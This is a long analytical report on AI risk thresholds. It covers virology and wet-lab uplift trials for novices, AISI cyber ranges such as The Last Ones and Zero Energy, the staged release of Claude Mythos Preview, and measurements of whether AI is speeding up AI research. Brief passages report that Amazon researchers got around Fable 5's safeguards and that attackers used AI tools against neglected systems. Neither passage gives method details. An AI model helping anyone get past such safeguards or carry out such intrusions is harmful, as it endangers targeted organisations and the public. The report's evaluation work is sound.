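The biology thresholds of the three leading companies partly concern people with little training or few resources. The cheapest tests don't involve such people, because they compare a model's answers with an expert's. A model might answer questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench, so separate evidence is needed on how models compare with experts and how much they help novices.

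### Models against virologists

The best-known comparison with experts is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed the test. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it measures how well AI systems give practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experts took the test. Each question listed four to ten statements, and an answer was right only if it picked out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten. The experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on average.

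A virologist may know little about laboratory work outside their specialty, so the comparison used questions from each expert's own area. OpenAI's o3 still did better than 94% of the virologists, according to an article for METR (2026) by a co-author of the laboratory trial described below. The conditions somewhat disadvantaged the experts, who would normally ask a colleague when stuck. The experts' average score was also so low that a model could double it and still get more than half the questions wrong.

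Models did less well on other tests from the same year. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a report by OpenAI, describes 108 questions in which a published laboratory procedure contains a serious error and the test-taker has to explain how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs provided the human baseline. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 54%. Every model tested, including o3, scored below both. The questions required written answers, unlike the VCT, which offered statements to choose from.

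By 2026 many of the older tests could no longer separate one strong model from another. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item-response theory to the results and found that many tasks were no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real dangers. Even an open-weight coding model scored roughly as well as the experts on the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest model was highly capable in biology, but not a clear advance on its predecessors.

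Newer tests are designed to measure something closer to a working scientist's judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 real decision points and asked them what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. Without scores from other scientists on the same records, we can't tell how far the agents are from human level, because two good biologists might also choose different experiments.

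### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much AI models help people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did longer computing tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

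On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone, about what they would have scored by guessing. With AI models they scored 27.7%, more than the experts' 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. Across all the tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds.

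This is a large uplift on the tests, but it is weaker evidence of what the novices could go on to do, since a person who copies a model's answer gets the model's score. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. The advantage also disappeared on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, which may have provided the help that a model would otherwise have given. Pay may also have affected the results. Most people taking the written tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so those without AI had little reason to keep working on a hard question.

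### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest test of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. It was a randomised controlled trial, so chance decided which novices got AI help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

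The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group, and no one was taught the laboratory techniques.

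The five tasks stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

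Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

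None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference was clearest in keeping cells alive, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could somewhat lower the chance of success or greatly raise it.

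The trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they actually saw, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An increase of that size, from 6.6% to about 12%, would matter for assessing the risk of biological weapons.

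The results made very large uplift unlikely, which surprised people. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. According to the METR article, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

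### A later trial of written plans

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that involved no laboratory work. They asked 527 people with limited technical training to write plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some participants had an unreleased AI model, others had only a search engine, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help.

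The model gave no "material" uplift in biology, where 139 people took part. It did give material uplift in the radiological domain, but Amazon then added safeguards and found that the uplift no longer met its criteria. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both in plans written with the model from the start and in revised plans, so a smaller real benefit would not have counted.

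In the same study, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level often enough to pass the study's test in all four domains, but only one domain showed material uplift. Biology had the lowest share of expert-level ratings, at 19%.

### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

Some laboratory skills come only from practice, such as keeping samples free of contamination or noticing that cells look unhealthy. Biologists call this "tacit knowledge". In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. But novices did better than expected at keeping cells alive, which the researchers had thought would be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

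A user also has to know what to ask. The VCT's questions come from experts, who have already worked out which details matter and described them in technical terms. A novice may leave out the detail that explains the failure. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could analyze photos of their experiments. LabBench supports this explanation. Its agents that chose the wrong next experiment often had the relevant knowledge and could use it after a one-sentence hint, which an experienced biologist could supply but a beginner usually could not.

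The models' own mistakes mattered more than the first analysis suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with planning on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, which seemed to show that they lacked hands-on skill. According to the notebooks, many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had a workable plan at their last attempt, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was 41%.

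Models often gave these participants wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same errors. They also handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people in the AI group who reached this stage had had a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also be more skilled with their hands. Still, it suggests that the result for mid-2025 models is a poor guide to current ones. The most useful next evidence would be a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, which no one has yet published.

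### What this means for a threshold about novices

Developers could once use tests against experts to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for helping novices, because a model that knew less than an ordinary biologist was unlikely to turn a beginner into a capable one. They can no longer make that argument, because models now outscore the experts on those tests.

Trials with novices measure something much closer to what the thresholds describe, but they leave much uncertain. The tasks in Active Site's trial were easier than a real attack because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the steps into one project. But a real attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, more practice with AI models, and better models.

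The average novice's performance may also be the wrong thing to measure. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at the cell task. If success at the DNA task had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about 2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks, but 6.6% did. A few people were evidently good at all three. A threshold for rare, severe harm should be based mainly on people like them. But with five successes in one group and four in the other, there are far too few to show how much AI helped such people.

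In the expected-harm model described earlier, making each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises expected harm by 40%, even if no more people try. A trial that recruits and pays its participants cannot measure whether AI would encourage more people to try. The companies' thresholds give no number, so two readers could accept the estimate of 1.4 and disagree about whether it meets a threshold.

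It is also unclear how much AI helps people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the evidence on uplift is mixed and that the size of the uplift may depend on the user's existing expertise. According to the METR article, a trial of expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

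### The decisions of 2025

Two companies had to decide on safeguards before any of these larger studies was available. Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials, in which novices worked on planning tasks, had shown notable uplift and contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, in some cases eight to ten.

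OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as "High" in biology as a precaution and added the safeguards required at that level.

The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, began five weeks after Anthropic's decision. The results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4's release, and four new leading models came out during the trial. A company that waited for this kind of proof would be testing models it had already replaced.

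With hindsight, Opus 4 probably did not help the average novice very much in the laboratory. This doesn't make the decision a mistake, because the trial's results don't rule out success rates more than twice as high, and in May 2025 most forecasters would have expected a larger effect than the trial found. Safeguards also take months to build, so the METR article recommends that companies have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need.

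### The cost to legitimate research

Most people who ask detailed questions about viruses are students, doctors and scientists. Suppose 100 of every million biology questions come from someone planning harm, and a filter stops 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a rare danger has this problem, and it mainly affects people who work on the same pathogens for good reasons. If a filter delays work on a vaccine, it harms people's health too.

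Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate research by placing fewer restrictions on known researchers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes a specialised life-sciences model that eligible organisations worldwide can use through a "trusted-access" programme. This helps a drug company or a university more than an independent scientist or a small laboratory that cannot easily prove its credentials.

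Acting on a mere possibility of harm is easiest to justify when the harm could be enormous and the precaution is narrow and reversible. A filter on a company's own service is such a precaution, because the company can loosen it if a good trial finds little uplift. Amazon's study shows how evidence can also direct safeguards to the domain that needs them. A developer cannot recall published weights after a worrying result, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models, even though these are the models scientists can adapt most freely.

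The rule becomes less useful over time. If no affordable test can rule out the danger, every new model will trigger the safeguards, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. Regular trials could partly restore that distinction. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but the METR article argues that later trials could be faster and suggests running them about twice a year. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against complacency in the meantime, because some forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

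Safeguards also need testing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used ordinary models from 2025, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra found that an early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the external filters would have stopped users, but without the outside test OpenAI might have released the model with only those filters working.

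## What changes when AI finds software flaws better than most specialists?

In cyber security, an AI agent can do the work itself on a computer, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to carry out a model's advice by hand. The agent also often gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt has succeeded. Testers can therefore go beyond written questions and check whether a model can break into a whole simulated network.

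### From puzzles to networks

The simplest tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and use a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sorts these tasks into four levels by the experience they typically require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the expert level at ten or more years in cyber security. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model completed expert tasks 73% of the time.

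AISI's levels are judgements about difficulty, not human baselines, so the 73% figure does not show what share of experts Mythos Preview would beat. Only eight of the 70 tasks AISI uses to compare models over time are at the expert level. The trend in cyber capability is clearer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends.

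Real attacks require many steps in the right order, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Completing a long sequence of steps is much harder than completing any one of them. If a model had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would finish about 3% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it would finish 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and models tend to stall at particular ones.

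Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results of a later round, which also included "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
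|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later test | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Mythos Preview, first test | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later test | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
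| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results also depend on elicitation. In the first test, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

### What a range leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders and lacks the defensive software that many companies use, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm might lead staff to disconnect a machine, and a human attacker risks prison. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of ranges, reached a similar conclusion in June. The systems it tested could complete a fair share of realistic attack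 tasks but were not yet reliable from start to finish.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study comparing AI agents with people, argues that tests now probably need active defenders. Such tests are more expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beats one company's security team might lose to another's, so testers would also need a baseline for the defenders.

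A range can also understate the danger because it measures success against one network, while a criminal can try many. Anterola and colleagues treat The Last Ones as the best public proxy for the abilities that company thresholds describe, but not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise companies for thresholds that rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers update as evidence arrives. In their phishing example, the inputs include the model's skill at writing convincing messages, how well attackers can choose their targets, how many messages they send, and what countermeasures the targets have. A high score for writing skill raises the estimated risk by an amount that depends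 on the rest of the diagram.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path planted for models to find, and it follows many recommended defensive practices, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected it to last much longer than it did.

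AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

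Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out luck, though they are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The results also weaken the objection that models succeed on cyber ranges only by following a path that someone left for them. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber attack.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what a user with unrestricted access could do, rather than an ordinary customer.

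Tests on real products show more of the models' limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the designers' difficulty ratings do not quite match how hard the challenges are for models.

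Whether these models are better than most specialists depends on the task. They complete work that AISI associates with a decade of experience, for less than any consultant could charge. But AISI's figures for humans are estimates, and results on the elite challenges suggest that the models still can't handle some targets.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*, the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and one in the video software FFmpeg was 16. Flaws that old had escaped many human reviewers, but a specialist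 might have found them with the same effort, since people may rarely have examined that part of the code.

Anthropic gave partners access to the model through Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security, according to Particle.news.

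Access then changed several times.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview went to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Early June | Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations, for a total of around 200 |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| June 12 | The US government issued an export control directive, and Mythos 5 became unavailable |
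| Later | Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with government approval |
| Later still | Mythos 5.1 went only to a small set of vetted organisations |

The June expansion covered more than 15 countries and required new partners to meet Anthropic's security requirements, 9to5Mac (2026) reported. A week later, Anthropic opened its most capable model to the public as Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

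According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards, and the export control directive came after the government learned of this. Anthropic then agreed to work more closely with the government on testing models before release, and began developing a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the later changes in access.

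Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. One of their arguments, as described by Epoch AI, was that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. The test results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence that the ability was harmless, because criminals may need months to adopt a new tool and software makers were fixing flaws in the meantime.

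### What attackers have done

Attackers were using AI well before Mythos Preview. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025 that Anthropic investigated. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

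In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as exposed login details, according to Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Software makers were meanwhile fixing flaws at record rates. In early November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws.

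On November 24, however, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used software made for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The AI tools made attackers faster, more persistent and more thorough at low cost. The tools were also easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

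The two reports are compatible if attackers mostly aimed AI at old weaknesses that organisations had neglected, as the NCSC describes. The word "marked" doesn't tell us the size of the rise, and some of it could come from organisations getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. The hardest tests measure whether a model can break into a carefully secured network, which the best models can do, but the attacks in the NCSC's report didn't need that skill. In the expected-harm model, AI mainly raised the number of attempts.

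### Attackers or defenders?

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers will benefit more in the short term. An attack either works or fails, and automated tools do well when success is that clear. Defenders have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that their defences worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive change can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

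This argument is stronger for running a network than for finding flaws in code. Software makers can test a fix before releasing it, and a good fix protects everyone who installs it. Defenders can also search systems that outsiders cannot see. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models on a test version of the institute's research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

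Much depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. Suppose that after a fix comes out, criminals need 20 days to turn the flaw into an attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the fix. The hospital is vulnerable for 10 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the hospital is vulnerable for 29 days. If the hospital can install the fix within a day, the criminals' extra speed gains them nothing. But AI also increases the number of fixes, and each one may break something the hospital relies on.

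After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. It advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A large bank may manage that, but a small clinic with one technician probably can't.

How long defenders have to prepare also depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. AISI tested two from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The estimate is more reliable for individual tasks than for cyber ranges, because AISI had only a few ranges. AISI also did little to optimise the open models' performance, so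 the estimate probably overstates the gap slightly.

Open models are also cheap. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much less capable on the range, but a criminal looking for neglected systems may not need the best model.

If the gap stayed the same, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the US think tank CSIS, reports a similar range of views about China. According to most assessments, China already has models with such cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

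On this evidence, attackers probably have the advantage against organisations that install fixes slowly. The makers of major software are better placed because they can use the best models early and write one fix for all their users. Those users benefit only when they install it.

### Staged access as a governance tool

Staged access means giving a model first to users the developer trusts and later to others, often with more safeguards. OpenAI also uses staged access, but on a faster schedule: it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to offer it to all paying customers within days. OpenAI relies more on controls for individual accounts, and has the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

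The main benefit of staged access is time, but the time is short. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, and some organisations need longer than that to install a routine update. The later partners had only about a week before a public version appeared, although that version had safeguards that theirs lacked. Staged access can also be reversed, unlike the publication of weights. The events of June showed that a developer can withdraw a model from its users within days.

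Which partners get access to the model matters more than how many do. A few maintainers of widely used software can protect millions of people who never see the model, which is a good reason to start with companies such as Microsoft and groups such as the Linux Foundation. This approach does less for a water company that runs old equipment nobody maintains. Without the money and staff to replace or isolate their systems, such organisations gain little from a model that finds more flaws in them.

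Staged access also gives a private company great power over who can defend themselves. Anthropic chose the partners, and some of them compete with firms it left out. The US government then showed that it could interrupt access for everyone, and Anthropic first restored it only for US organisations. A hospital or power company in another country would be unwise to build its defences around a model when a foreign government can cut off its access.

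Vetting cannot stop attackers who use open models or buy stolen access to commercial ones. The NCSC found attackers doing both. A developer also cannot control when its competitors release equally capable models. The policy works best when a developer has a clear lead, its partners fix flaws quickly, and the public version's safeguards are hard to bypass. The bypass Amazon's researchers found is a reason to have outsiders test those safeguards before general release.

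Staged access was still a reasonable choice for Mythos Preview. Immediate public release would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and attackers can generally act faster. Keeping the model entirely private would have left the flaws in place for the next developer's model to find. It is harder to judge how much the head start helped defenders. The share of affected machines that had received the fixes by the time a comparable model became public would be a better measure than the number of flaws found.

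## How would we know that AI is doing the work of AI researchers?

Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, has its own threshold because it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace its old computer equipment. At the usual pace of AI research, its new defences must withstand AI systems 12 months more advanced than today's. If that pace doubles, they must withstand systems that would otherwise have taken 24 months to appear. Anterola and colleagues add that automated research could worsen the concentration of power.

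In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, examined their case and found empirical support for the claim that AI is rapidly taking over the research, but thought it much less clear how much this would speed up AI progress. Developers have based thresholds on each of these two claims.

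### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

One kind of threshold compares AI with a person in a job. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The other kind is based on the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work. OpenAI's framework uses both for its Critical level, which a model reaches if it is a superhuman research scientist or if it brings about a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running.

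A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. If AI does 80% of a researcher's work almost instantly and the researcher does the rest at the usual speed, the researcher finishes five times as much work, although AI has replaced nobody. Conversely, AI might do everything an entry-level researcher does and hardly speed up research, if the company already has more ideas than it has the computing power to test.

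This difference was part of a dispute over Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Among other objections, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also objects that the company relied substantially on material outsiders could not see, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how badly people estimate such things. These were criticisms of Anthropic's argument, and the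 risk may still have been low.

Anthropic's later measurements show how far the two standards can diverge. The company's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its lead on Anthropic's index of general capability was only 1.5 points, about a month of progress, so a developer that watched only that index could miss a model like this. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic left out many general skills because it built the model for internal work.

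Testing whether a new model can replace AI researchers can also give earlier warning than tracking the pace of progress. A developer can run the tests before its staff start using the model, but a speedup becomes visible only after months.

### Detecting a change of pace

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

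Anterola and colleagues propose a three-step test for the pace of progress: measure AI progress, determine a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. A developer's choices at each step can change the result.

Measuring progress requires a scale with equal steps, and benchmark scores alone cannot guarantee one. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" therefore always means twice as fast on a particular index.

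The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year on average, but by 14 points a year during its best 18 months. A new rate of 20 points a year would be twice the average but only about 1.4 times the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic's wording uses the fastest sustained rate, which is the stricter standard.

A break in the trend takes time to detect. If a model's score can be off by three points and progress speeds up from 10 to 20 points a year, the newest model will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is within the margin of error. After a year it will be 10 points above, but by then the company will have had a year of faster progress. Epoch AI had a related problem when it looked for acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. It had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models appeared, too few to be confident of detecting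 a change.

Anterola and colleagues' three steps do not identify the cause of a break, which could be a large purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's second condition covers the cause, but it is much harder to check because nobody can rerun the year without AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough outside attempt to answer both questions. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

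| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |

The main estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, in a jump at Mythos Preview.

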